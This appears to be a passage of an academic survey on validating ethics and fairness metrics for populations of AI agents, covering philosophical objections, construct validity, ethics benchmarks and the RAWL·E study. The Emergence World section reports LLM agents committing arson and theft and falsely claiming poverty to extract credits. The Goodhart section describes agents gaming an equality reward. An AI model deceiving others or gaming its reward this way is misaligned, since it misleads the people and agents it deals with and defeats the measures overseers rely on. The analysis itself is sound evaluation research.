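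An equality score would distinguish the farms, but equal shares might not satisfy Ana either. Ikeda (2010), in *ロールズの功利主義批判と「人格の区分の重視」*, argues that Rawls's objection is about justification and not only unequal distribution. On this interpretation, people are more than containers for satisfaction, and each can demand a justification that makes sense from their own point of view. If Ana did all the work and Ben took half the net gain, the equality score would be perfect, but Ana could still ask why Ben should get half.

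The objection applies only if the agents are separate persons. A company that adds up the deliveries of a hundred robots does not wrong the robot that made the fewest.

### Standing

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that many egalitarians have concentrated on how much people have and neglected how they stand in relation to one another. She thinks egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community of equals, where people accept an obligation to justify their actions to one another by principles the others can accept.

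Two hypothetical villages each have ten agents, and every agent receives 10 units of food a day. In the council village, the agents decide together how to divide the food, and anyone can object. In the master village, one agent controls all the food and has always handed out equal rations, but it could cut anyone's ration at any time for any reason.

The two villages could have identical records of food, trust and cooperation. But nine agents in the master village live at the mercy of the tenth, and Anderson considers this a loss of freedom. Metrics computed only from what happened will miss this difference, because it lies in what the master could do. To detect it, researchers would have to examine the rules of the environment, which determine what each agent can do to the others.

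In *Durable Social Hierarchies*, an essay for the SSRC, Anderson gives real examples of inequality that equal shares would not remove. Racially segregated schools in the United States would have been unequal even with equal funding, because the point of segregation was to stigmatise black people. She distinguishes hierarchies of power, status and standing. Power lets people order others around, status brings esteem or contempt, and standing determines whose interests count when others make decisions. Binkyte's ratings of respect might detect contempt, but they could miss a hierarchy of power in which those giving the orders are polite.

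Defenders of equality scores could reply that power is another good, and that the master village distributes it very unequally. This is reasonable, but it means that equal rations are not enough. Anderson also accepts that distribution affects relationships, since people with very little property may have to depend on those with more. An equality score can therefore be evidence of equal standing, even if it does not measure it.

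### Responsibility

Suppose two hospitals use the same software agents to allocate beds, and ten patients wrongly miss out at each. At the first hospital, a named doctor has to explain the decisions and correct mistakes. At the second, the staff blame the software company and the company blames the staff. The agents behave identically and the allocations are equally fair by any metric, but patients at the second hospital have nobody to hold responsible. That is a reason to judge the second hospital more harshly.

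The philosopher Vincent Müller, writing for AI4Europe (2021), argues that the agents cannot take responsibility themselves. Something has obligations only if it is responsible for its actions, which requires it to know what it is doing and to be able to do otherwise. Müller compares an autonomous car, which brakes if a person on the road is not moving, with a toaster, which heats up if someone has pressed the button and it is not too hot. Both follow the same rule: if *H* = 1 and *M* = 0, set *B* to 1. The car's rule sounds like an obligation when we put it into words, but nobody thinks the toaster is obliged to heat up.

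Müller calls it a "behaviourist trap" to assume that a machine is like us because it behaves like us. Inferring from a cooperation rate that agents care about one another is an example. But he does think there are good machines, in the sense that a sharp knife is a good knife. A good machine contributes to the happiness of humans and other animals, and its makers are responsible if it does not. Designers could call a population of agents "good" in this sense if they could show that it serves people well.

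In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) raise related doubts about building machines that reason morally without human input. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could harm someone, so it needs safety training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They also describe Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. It deals with matters of life and death, but the human operator makes the decisions.

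Van Wynsberghe and Robbins discuss individual machines, but their distinction also applies to populations. Agents that allocate hospital beds could cooperate perfectly even if neither the individual agents nor the group had a moral role. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object to reducing ethics to safety, and would prefer developers to call a safe robot safe. Designers could likewise call a population with equal shares "equal". This would convey everything the score supports without suggesting that the agents care about fairness.

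These doubts are most serious when "ethical" describes the agents, or a population entirely of machines. They are less serious for Chopra and Singh, who apply the word to systems that include people and organisations. A hospital can have an ethical way of allocating beds even if its software cannot reason about ethics.

### Whether the agents can be wronged

Several of these pairs assume that the agents are moral patients. If simulated foragers are not, nobody loses anything in the theft village or benefits from equal shares in the gift village. The equality score then describes a model of fairness, much as a flight simulator can model a crash in which nobody dies. People could still learn from the model how to manage a real commons, but its value would depend on how well it represents them and how they use the results.

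If the agents are moral patients, the experiments need a moral justification. The simulations by Kremer-Herman and colleagues began with 125,000 agents in total for each decision rule, and many of these agents were killed or starved to death. Those deaths are harmless if the agents are only entries in a computer's memory, but if the agents could suffer, the researchers would have had to justify running the simulations, however well the utilitarian societies did.

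Even then, reward might not measure wellbeing. A designer could multiply every reward by ten without changing which strategy is best for each agent, but it would be odd to conclude that this made everyone ten times better off. Two populations could also have the same rewards, equally distributed, but differ in wellbeing because of something nobody recorded, such as how often the designers reset the agents.

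Bench-Capon discusses a hierarchy of human needs that runs from food and safety to friendship, esteem and self-fulfilment. He writes that software agents "do not have needs, or if they do, not these needs", so an agent whose food counter reaches zero may not be hungry. Someone who claims that a simulated population is flourishing has to explain what is good for its members and show that their rewards correspond to it.

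Moral status matters in mixed populations too. Suppose nine members of a group receive 10 units of food and the tenth receives 2. The equality score is about 0.92 whether the tenth is a program or the only human. If the programs are not moral patients, the person's hunger is the only thing in this distribution that matters morally, but a program's smaller share would lower the score just as much.

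### Adding the missing variables

Defenders of metrics have a good reply to all these pairs. A critic who constructs a pair has to say how the populations differ, and researchers can then record that difference, such as whether each transfer was a gift or a theft, who can cut whose ration, or who has to answer for mistakes. If moral differences always depend on factual differences, researchers will always have something more to record.

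Making this reply means accepting that the original metric was incomplete, but the reply also shows how to improve the metric. How much it can be improved depends on what it leaves out. The table lists what researchers could record for each omission and what they would still have to judge.

| Omission | What researchers could record | What they would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | The agents' programs, and their behaviour when cooperation stops paying | Whether motives matter if conduct is the same |
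| History | Who gathered, gave or took each unit | Which ways of acquiring food are legitimate |
| People outside the count | Gains and losses to everyone affected | How much weight each claim deserves |
| Separate persons | Each individual's gains and losses over time | When one person's gain justifies another's loss |
| Standing | Who can command, block or punish whom | When power becomes domination |
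| Responsibility | Who has to explain and correct mistakes | Who ought to answer for them |
| Moral status | How the agents work internally | What makes something a moral patient |

When metrics leave out history or outsiders, the main problem is usually missing data. Almost everyone would condemn taking food from a sleeping forager, so a record of who moved each unit is enough to tell the theft village from the gift village. Once researchers discover that the food belongs to a nearby village, they can count that village's losses.

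More data cannot settle how to weigh one consideration against another. Suppose the equal village has an equality score of 1, but its members stole 10% of the food. The honest village has an equality score of 0.8 and no theft. A researcher combines the two considerations:

index = *w* × equality + (1 − *w*) × share of food acquired without theft

Here *w* is the weight given to equality. The equal village scores higher if *w* is more than one third, and the honest village scores higher if it is less. Nobody could find the right weight by running the simulation again.

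The researcher could ask people which weight they prefer, but that would only show what they accept. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that the public may accept phones that track their location, but that doesn't make the practice acceptable. Agreement on a definition would not help much either. Rawls observes that people with different ideas of justice can agree that just rules strike a "proper balance between competing claims", because each can interpret "proper balance" according to their own principles.

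Researchers also have to decide what counts as consent before they can record it. Suppose one agent owns the only well, and nine others agree to give it half their food in return for water. A researcher who treats any agreement made without threats as consent will record nine voluntary exchanges, while another might record nine cases of coercion because the agents had no real alternative.

The philosophers discussed here do not agree on a rule for settling the matter. Nozick rules out theft, fraud, enslavement and forcibly excluding competitors, but he does not try to state the full principle of just transfer. Anderson thinks private domination violates people's freedom even if they entered it by contract, so for her the agreement might not be enough. It would help to know whether the agents were aware of another well, or whether their designer had programmed them to accept any offer. But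 someone still has to decide how bad the alternatives must be before agreement no longer counts as consent.

### When an omission does not matter

A consequentialist can consider some of these pairs without changing the verdict. If customers get correct change in both markets and always will, the shopkeepers' motives don't affect anyone's welfare. We may still prefer the duty market because, in real life, people who are honest only for profit tend to cheat when they can get away with it. The example rules out that risk, but we may fail to set it aside completely.

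On this view, motives, history and power matter because they help predict what will happen. Bench-Capon explains that some consequentialists judge actions by their expected rather than actual consequences. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the master will cut everyone's ration. The chance of at least one cut in a year is about 97%, so a consequentialist has a strong objection to the master village even if its record so far is perfect.

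Bench-Capon's version of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper shows why a consequentialist might also care about history. In summer, each agent chooses to work or play. In winter, an agent that worked can either feast on its surplus or give food to one that played and will otherwise die. Saving a life seems more important than a feast, but giving food also condones the decision to play, and if everyone plays, everyone dies. A consequentialist who wants good general rules may therefore treat an agent that played all summer differently from one whose crop failed, although both are equally hungry. Bench-Capon's diagram of the whole community cannot show this difference, because it does not distinguish individual agents' actions.

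Some disagreement remains even when everyone accepts the same predictions. If it were certain that the master would never abuse its power, Anderson would still object to the arrangement, but a consequentialist who cares only about welfare might not.

The consequentialist answer also helps the designers of the invented society less than they might hope, because none of their three scores measures how well off everyone is.

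## Checking that the metric measures what its name says

Recording more about a population does not help if the numbers measure something other than what their names suggest. The invented society's trust rating, for example, might reflect how much food the agents had. Social scientists use "construct" for a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or trust. Construct validity is how well a measure captures its construct. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), it has received little attention in AI evaluation.

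In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many unfair results come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure. In one of their examples, US healthcare providers use software to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The software treats a patient's future costs as a measure of their needs. But people with poor access to care cost less than equally ill people with good access, and black patients often have poorer access. A model could therefore underestimate black patients' needs even if it predicted costs perfectly. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were black.

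Fairness is especially hard to measure because people understand it in conflicting ways. When two fairness measures disagree, one may be faulty, or they may measure different ideas of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach think that each side in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, had a reasonable measure of a different idea of fairness. In their view, the disagreement was about values, and the mathematics made this harder for the people affected to see. Designers therefore need to say which idea of fairness they mean before anyone can check their measure.

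### Turning validity into checks

A measure should first be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when what it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whose score for effectiveness rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. The equivalent check for a simulation is to rerun it from the same starting point. If the invented society's equality score varied between 0.60 and 0.95 over twenty runs, the reported 0.95 would be a lucky result and would not show how the design usually performs.

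Jacobs and Wallach then distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. The simplest, face validity, is whether the results look plausible. The table covers the other six in five checks because predictive and hypothesis validity overlap.

| Check | Jacobs and Wallach's term | A question about the invented society |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Content validity | Does the cooperation rate include every important kind of help, and nothing else? |
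| Agreement | Convergent validity | Do agents with high trust ratings also check their partners' work less often? |
| Distinctness | Discriminant validity | Does the trust rating rise when food is plentiful, even if agents keep no more promises? |
| Prediction | Predictive and hypothesis validity | Do societies with high trust recover faster from a bad harvest? |
| Effects | Consequential validity | Who gains and who loses if people use the scores to choose between societies? |

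Agreement between two measures is weak evidence that they measure what their names say if they share a flaw. Several tools for predicting crime might agree closely because they all count arrests, which leave out undetected crimes and include false arrests.

Jacobs and Wallach include the check on effects because measures can change how people understand the thing measured. Schools that judge teachers by test results, for instance, may come to treat good teaching as whatever raises those results. The effects of a measure may seem a separate question from its accuracy, since a thermometer is no less accurate when somebody misuses it, but even someone who thinks so should want to know a score's effects before using it.

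Validity is a matter of degree, so none of these checks is a simple pass or fail.

### Whether anyone can benchmark ethics

A benchmark is a set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. They discuss the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people choose who should die when a self-driving car can't avoid an accident. If developers scored a car by how closely its choices matched the players' average answers, a high score would show that the car agreed with the players, not that its choices were right. LaCroix and Luccioni add that moral dilemmas make poor test questions because they are designed to have no right answer.

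They also argue more generally that a benchmark needs correct answers, so a benchmark for ethics assumes that some moral claims are true and that we can find out which. Moral realists accept that there are moral facts. But error theorists think all moral claims are false, and emotivists think moral claims express feelings and so cannot be true or false. If either group is right, there are no correct answers to compare a system's answers with.

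In the version published in 2025, LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a benchmark may not need moral facts, since software can learn to recognise unicorns in pictures although unicorns do not exist. They reply that the pictures exist and supply the correct answers. Social conventions also exist and could supply the answers for a moral test, but the test would then measure agreement with conventions, which does not seem to be what researchers who claim to measure ethics have in mind.

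They also argue that a benchmark would fail even if there were moral facts, because the world contains far more situations than any test can cover. Rare situations can be the most dangerous, and a system may never have encountered anything like them.

The argument from metaethics shows that an ethics benchmark rests on a disputed assumption, but it doesn't show that such a benchmark is impossible. In 2022 LaCroix and Luccioni called it incoherent to ask how ethical a system's decisions are. They moved some way towards this conclusion in the published version, which calls the question "question-begging (at best) and incoherent (at worst)". The argument from rare situations is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof. But a driving test also covers few of the situations a driver will meet, and it still provides some evidence of who can drive. Both arguments therefore weaken the identity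 reading more than the evidence reading.

LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because values always belong to somebody. A researcher who claims to measure values has to say which values and whose. LaCroix and Luccioni also ask whose values shape AI research itself, citing an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers that found performance was the most common value, present in 87% of them. Their proposal would make many claims about populations clearer. For example, "these agents divide food as their designers wanted" is easier to test than "these agents are ethical". But we would still need to ask whether the designers wanted the right thing, and whether the score measures what they wanted.

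### What existing tests of ethics measure

In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) examine ETHICS, a dataset they describe as probably the most cited test of language models' ethical abilities. It has separate questions for several moral theories. The questions on deontology, which emphasises duties, test whether a model understands moral rules. Those on utilitarianism are about which of two situations is more pleasant, and those on virtue ethics are about character traits.

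Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin object that these topics do not separate the theories. Many utilitarians value things other than pleasure. Rule utilitarians also want people to follow rules, but they choose the rules with the best consequences. A model that follows the rule "keep your promises" could therefore be applying either theory, and a test would have to ask why the rule is a good one to tell which. Population metrics have the same problem, since a high minimum return is compatible with maximin but could also result from a policy that maximises the total.

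The two researchers, both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 random questions from each of the three categories. They disagreed with the original answers to 19% of the utilitarian questions. Missing context was also a common fault, affecting 17% of the utilitarian questions and 8% of the deontology ones. Another 18% of the deontology questions did not test ethics, because a model could answer them just by knowing what is physically impossible. With samples of this size, the true rates could easily be several percentage points higher or lower. The philosophers may also be wrong in some of the 19% of cases where they disagreed with the original labellers.

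They suggest starting from questionnaires that psychologists have validated in several cultures, such as a revised version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. This would probably improve coverage and reliability, but it would not answer LaCroix and Luccioni's objection, because a questionnaire about people's moral views doesn't measure whether those views are correct.

Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, survey a wider range of tests and still want the field to agree on a standard. They find that benchmark designers rarely state which ability they are testing, such as moral judgement (a chatbot says that creating revenge porn is wrong) or moral decision-making (it refuses to create any). Tests of language models mostly measure judgement, while people who deploy machines usually care more about decisions. Researchers also concentrate on difficult dilemmas,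 though it may be more urgent to test whether a household robot will interrupt its work to stop a child falling down the stairs.

Dennis and colleagues want a standard to specify four things:

- the ability it tests
- whether the machine will act or only advise a person
- which morally relevant considerations the machine should take into account and explain
- the range of acceptable answers, where there is no single correct one

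They also want researchers to record the exact version and settings of each language model, because companies can change a model's behaviour without changing its name.

The fourth requirement partly answers LaCroix and Luccioni. A test can accept several answers to a hard dilemma and still reject a robot that ignores the falling child. Someone has to decide which answers are acceptable, but people who disagree about metaethics can often agree about clear cases. Because Dennis and colleagues emphasize explanations, an evaluator can also credit a machine with competent reasoning while disagreeing with its choice.

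*MoReBench* (2025) takes up this last idea by scoring a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. This can expose a model that reaches an acceptable answer for a bad reason, such as returning a lost wallet only because the owner is rich. But a written explanation may not describe the process that produced the answer, so a good reasoning score is evidence of what the model can write, but only indirect evidence of how it decides.

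### Which objections apply to populations

The lack of agreed answers is just as serious for populations when researchers call a score ethical. It is less serious when they claim only to measure equality or promise-keeping, because the number of promises the agents kept is a matter of fact. Population metrics also have an advantage over questionnaires because they usually record what agents do, not only what agents say is right.

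Other problems are worse for populations than for single agents. Ten agents with three possible actions each can act in 59,049 combinations in a single step, so tests of a population cover an even smaller share of what could happen. If the agents use models from several companies, an update to any one model could change how all of them behave.

Wrong labels can affect a metric when somebody has to interpret the agents' actions, for example to decide whether a remark was a lie, but not when software computes the metric directly from a record of actions. Researchers often use another language model to do the interpreting. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines this practice using Jacobs and Wallach's framework.

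### How *Emergence World* measures a society

Most of these problems appear in *Emergence World*, a study by the company Emergence AI on its own platform. Ten agents live in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. They can use over 120 tools to talk, write, vote, pay one another or commit crimes. Each agent starts with 3 credits. It needs credits to recharge its energy and dies if its energy runs out. Agents earn more credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on grants. They can also pass laws with 70% support.

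The researchers ran five worlds for 15 days each, with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In four of them, a single model controlled all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth world had agents controlled by all four models.

The study uses eleven indicators. It measures social ties in three ways. "Bonds" is the share of the 90 possible one-way relationships that agents ever declared, and "richness" is the share of the 20 available relationship types that they used. Simpson's *D* measures how evenly the declared relationships are spread over the types:

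*D* = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

Here *p*₁ is the share of relationships of the first type, and so on. If half are friendships and half are rivalries, *D* is 0.5.

The study reports two measures of the economy: the Gini index of credits and "velocity", the number of credits that agents voluntarily transfer per agent per day. It also has two indicators of rule-breaking. One counts completed punches, thefts and arson attacks, and the other covers "soft violations", such as deception and bribery, which agents commit through ordinary speech. To find soft violations, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 70,489 recorded actions, and they compared the suspected deceptions with the records of credits, votes and events.

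| World | Agents alive at the end | Completed crimes | Confirmed deceptions | Gini index | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | None | 18, plus 11 in declared experiments | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Gemini | 10 | Rose steadily for 15 days | 5 | 0.51 | 1.40 |
| Grok | 0 | Rose fast until all agents died | 4 | Undefined | Undefined |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very few | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose fast, then levelled off | 12 | 0.59 | 4.44 |

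No world met the study's own standard for a well-functioning economy, a Gini index below 0.40 with a velocity above 1.

### Good scores alongside serious violations

The Gemini world looked good on some indicators despite violence that the researchers rated as extreme. Its agents punched, robbed and set fires throughout the 15 days. Yet all ten survived, they declared more relationships than agents in any other world for which the study's discussion gives a figure, and the share of votes in favour of proposals fell within the range the study calls healthy.

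The mixed world had the most public writing, the most varied relationships and the fastest exchange of credits. It also had 237 recorded violations, seven of its ten agents died, and its Gini index was the highest, at 0.59. That index covers only the three survivors, and the maximum for three agents is 0.67, so 0.59 is close to the maximum. The Claude world's index was 0.48, a little over half the maximum of 0.90 for its ten agents. The raw scores therefore understate the difference in inequality between the two worlds.

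The Claude world had no crimes, but its agents repeatedly lied about money. They told others that they had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent them one, while the records showed that they had credits to spend. Someone who judged the society by its crime count would miss these lies.

*Emergence World* does not call any of these societies ethical, and it warns that no single indicator is enough to describe a society. Reporting crime and deception separately was a good decision because a combined score could have hidden the difference. But the set is informative only if the indicators in it are, so each one still needs to pass the checks.

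### Applying the checks

**Reliability.** The researchers ran each world several times but report one representative run. They say the overall pattern stayed the same while the numbers varied, and they make no statistical claims about which model is best. Without the other runs' figures, a reader can't tell whether the gap between Gini indices of 0.48 and 0.51 is larger than the variation between runs.

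Some of the counts also conflict. The table of violations records 28 arson attacks by an agent called Flora, while a later description gives 56. The count should cover only punches, thefts and arson, but the three violations listed for an agent called Kade include an act of intimidation. The researchers also assigned each world's overall outcome label themselves. They define "collapse" as fewer than half the agents remaining before the end, which fits the GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds, yet they label these "dysfunction" and "complexity". These problems don't change the broad contrast between worlds, but small differences deserve little weight.

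The indicator for "safety and public order" counts only three crimes, so the GPT-5-mini world did very well on it even though everybody died. The bonds score is too broad, because it includes relationships that few people would call bonds. It counts an agent's declaration that another is a "rival", even if the other agent doesn't return it, so a town where everyone is a rival could score 1.

The public writing metric is meant to measure how much a society documents its experience. But agents have a need for "influence", which they can restore by publishing blog posts, and their constitution requires them to take part in the public noticeboard. A high count may therefore show that agents were meeting a need or obeying a rule.

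**Agreement.** The study counts violations in the mixed world in two ways. The record of completed crimes gives 237, while the language model flagged 600 actions, only 28 of them for deception. Much of the difference arises because the language model also counted failed attempts and later mentions of a crime. A theft could therefore be counted twice if an agent wrote about it in its diary.

The flags for deception were not much better. Of the 81 flags across all five worlds, the researchers confirmed 39, set aside 11 that belonged to declared experiments, rejected 14 and could not check 17. Some of the rejected flags were for agents' truthful reports of a theft or an arson attack. Checking every flag against the records greatly improved the measure, but it could not find lies that the language model had missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the world of another Gemini model, which the researchers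 acknowledge may have introduced bias.

Velocity excludes theft but includes gifts that agents obtain by lying. If an agent falsely claims to be dying and another sends it a credit, the transfer counts as voluntary and the economy looks more active. Researchers could fix this by checking transfers against the confirmed deceptions.

Simpson's *D* depends on the number of relationship types as well as how evenly agents use them. The study counts a distribution as roughly even if *D* is above 0.75. A society that divides its relationships perfectly evenly among four types scores exactly 0.75, so it doesn't count as roughly even.

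The approval rate has a less obvious flaw, since it may depend on the order in which agents vote. In the Claude world, 98% of votes supported the proposals, which counts as rubber-stamping in the study. But a proposal passes automatically once six agents besides its author support it. Suppose six of the other nine agents support a proposal and three oppose it. If the supporters vote first and voting then closes, approval is 100%. If all nine vote, it is 67%, which counts as healthy. The Claude world averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so automatic passing may explain part of its apparent conformity.

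The number of confirmed deceptions partly depends on how long a society lasted. The Claude world had 18 cases of false poverty and the Grok world had 4, but all the Grok agents died within four days, according to the study. If all ten had lived for all four days, their rate would be 0.10 cases per agent per day, against 0.12 in the Claude world. One lie told to five agents also counts as five cases. All 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes.

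**Prediction.** We might expect a society with little crime to be more likely to survive. In the four worlds with a single model, crime and survival were unrelated:

| | Little or no crime | A lot of crime |
|---|---|---|
| All agents survived | Claude | Gemini |
| All agents died | GPT-5-mini | Grok |

Four runs are too few to show that crime doesn't matter, but they don't support using the crime count to predict survival. The researchers suggest that an operator could predict how a society will turn out from its first week, because the worlds had already diverged by then. To test this, they would need to forecast new runs, especially since the Grok world ended within that week.

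A company that chose a model by crime count alone might pick GPT-5-mini, whose agents committed few crimes but failed to keep themselves alive. One that chose by survival might pick Gemini. The study discourages both uses, explaining that it mostly tested cheaper versions of each company's models and was not intended to rank them. Its prompts and records are public, so others can check the scores.

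### Role-play, prompts and the choice of model

The researchers kept the instructions the same in all five worlds, so the instructions alone can't explain why the worlds differed. But the results show how each model responded to these particular instructions, some of which encouraged conflict.

Despite its title, the conflict mediator had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" and use "physical confrontations". The intelligence specialist's role description included "Take what you can". All agents were told that they could restore their influence by punching or intimidating others, then warned in the next sentence that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description restricted its use to characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". An agent that burned down a library might therefore have been indifferent to harm or just playing a dramatic part.

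The study also leaves unclear whether the agents had been told not to lie. It lists deception among the explicit prohibitions, but defines soft violations as actions that break no explicit rule. The prompts and starting constitution it reprints prohibit violence, theft and arson, but contain no general ban on lying. If the Claude agents knew lying was forbidden, they broke a rule when they made false pleas. If they didn't, they still deceived one another, but the study provides less evidence about whether they follow rules.

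Roles and models are hard to separate in the mixed world. Among the three Gemini agents there, violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions, 3.1% of Mira's and 0.6% of those of Anchor, the conflict mediator. These differences must come from something other than the model, such as the agents' roles, their histories or chance. They do not simply reflect how aggressive the instructions were, since Anchor had been told to start conflicts and had the lowest rate.

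The researchers also claim that agents adapt to the norms around them. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and 0.4% in the mixed world. But the first figure covers ten roles and the second covers three, so the different roles could explain part of the drop. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both worlds.

Kade's case is more direct, because Kade had the same role and the same Claude model in both worlds. It committed no violations in the Claude world, but in the mixed world, after Flora had burned its home twice, it threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. This suggests that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours, although retaliating against Flora is different from adopting Flora's norms.

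To find out how much the wording matters, researchers could remove the influence reward for violence, give the conflict mediator a peaceful description and rerun every world. Fish and colleagues found that a small change in the instructions substantially raised prices in their simulated market. If a small change had a similar effect on the crime count, the count would measure the model and prompt together and shouldn't be attributed to the model alone.

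### Two other simulations

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* adds the Gini index of city blocks because its main metric, the ratio of actual to attainable welfare, could fail to show that a city was unbalanced.

Suppose 100 residents can live in four blocks, and each is fully satisfied if their block has between 20 and 50 people. If 25 live in each block, the welfare ratio is 1 and the Gini index of the block populations is 0. If 50 live in each of two blocks and the others are empty, everyone is still fully satisfied and the ratio is still 1, but the Gini index is 0.5.

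The second number adds information, but its name could mislead. It measures how evenly people are spread over blocks, not how equally well off they are, and nobody in the example is worse off because two blocks are empty. Neither number measures altruism on its own. A resident who moves to a better block may raise the total without giving anything up. To identify altruism, researchers would need to compare each move's effect on the resident with its effect on everyone else.

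Simulations of moral evolution, such as one presented in 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, raise a different question of validity. They can show which dispositions spread under given conditions, but success in a simulation does not measure moral goodness. A disposition can spread because it helps everyone or because those who have it drive out their neighbours. The outcome also depends on the conditions, since cheats may do well if food is scarce and agents cannot recognise one another, while cooperators may do better if agents remember who cheated them.

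Language models have probably been trained on a great deal of writing about evolution and morality. Dennis and colleagues mention a similar problem with a test based on fables, since models may have memorised the morals. A model told to play an altruist in a tribe of foragers may imitate descriptions of altruists in its training data, and the simulation may then reproduce a familiar theory without testing it. Researchers could check for this by replacing the word "altruist" with a neutral description of the agent's goals, changing the payoffs so that the familiar theory no longer fits, and repeating the simulation with models from several companies.

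## What changes when agents are trained on the metric

Researchers can compute a population metric after a run to find out how the agents behaved, or they can build it into the rewards the agents learn from. For example, the designers of the invented society might give every agent a bonus whenever the equality score rises. This could make the society fairer, but it also changes how much we can infer from a high score.

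Changing the reward is the usual way to train agents to behave ethically. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews research on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error. Of the studies it covers, 22 changed the reward function and 8 changed the policy, which determines what an agent does in each situation. The review gives the total number of studies as 62 in one place and 48 in another, so any percentage would be rough. The only family of test cases to see much use involved sharing resources fairly among several agents.

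### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, a hospital under pressure to cut waiting times can start measuring them later instead of treating patients sooner. Learning agents can go wrong in the same way without intending to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. An agent given extra reward for equality might learn to share its food, or to destroy the food of whoever has most.

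If a metric is read as evidence that a society is ethical, training agents on it can weaken that evidence. In the earlier invented example, 90% of ethical societies and 30% of the others scored high, so a high score raised the probability that a society was ethical from 20% to 43%. Suppose training raises those two rates to 95% and 80%. A high score would then raise the probability only from 20% to 23%.

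Training may still do some good. If it also doubles the share of ethical societies to 40%, about 44% of the high-scoring ones will be ethical. The designers then have better societies, but they can hardly use the score to tell which ones are ethical.

Testing agents on the quantity they learned to increase is also partly circular. A good result shows that the training worked, which is informative because training can fail. Evidence of anything more has to come from improvements that the reward did not directly encourage.

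### A society trained on maximin

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) trained agents to follow maximin, the principle of prioritising whoever is worst off. They argue that agents may learn unethical norms if they simply copy the behaviour around them, so their method, RAWL·E, starts from a moral principle. This makes their moral premise explicit, although a critic could still reject it.

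Four agents move around a grid, where they can pick berries, eat them or throw them to one another. In the "capabilities" scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the "allotment" scenario, each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more than others. A run lasts at most 50 steps, and Woodgate and colleagues tested each society on 2,000 runs.

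An agent's well-being is an estimate of how long it can survive, based on its health and the berries it carries. After each action, an "ethics module" compares the lowest well-being in the group with the lowest before the action. If this minimum has risen, the agent receives a bonus of 0.4. It is less clear when the agent receives a penalty of 0.4. According to the formula, the penalty applies whenever the minimum falls, but according to the description of the experiment, it applies when the agent could have raised the minimum and did not.

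The comparison society used the same learning method without the ethics module. Its agents received a reward of 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. RAWL·E agents received 0.8 for eating and 0.5 for throwing, plus a bonus of 0.4 if the throw raised the minimum, for a total of 0.9. They therefore received slightly more reward for helping the worst-off agent than for eating.

These are the average results for the allotments:

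| Measure | Comparison society | RAWL·E society | Does the bonus encourage it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | Yes, directly |
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | Indirectly |
| Gini index of berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 | Indirectly |
| Minimum berries eaten | 3.79 | 4.50 | Indirectly |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | No |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | No |
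| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 | No |

The rise in minimum well-being shows that the agents learned the behaviour they were rewarded for. Lower inequality is a little more informative, because maximin does not require it. But the agents helped mainly by throwing berries to others, and giving to someone poorer usually reduces inequality.

The 16% rise in total well-being is the most interesting result, because the bonus did not guarantee it. A berry counts equally for whoever carries it, so a throw leaves the total unchanged. In the capabilities scenario, the total rose by only 5%.

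The other measures offer less support. Woodgate and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in total berries eaten, or in the number eaten by the agent that ate least. Yet in their summary they cite higher consumption as the sign that social welfare improved. The difference in survival was statistically significant but negligible in size. The survival results are also hard to interpret because they conflict with the published settings. Agents start with 5 units of health and lose 0.01 per step, so none should die within 50 steps. But the averages are below 50, which means that in some runs every agent died before then.

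The experiment also cannot show that maximin was responsible, because it compared the maximin agents only with agents that had no ethics module. A bonus for raising the group's total, or simply a larger reward for throwing, might have worked as well. Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers generally compare ethical agents with agents that make no attempt at ethics, as here, and seldom with agents that follow a different theory.

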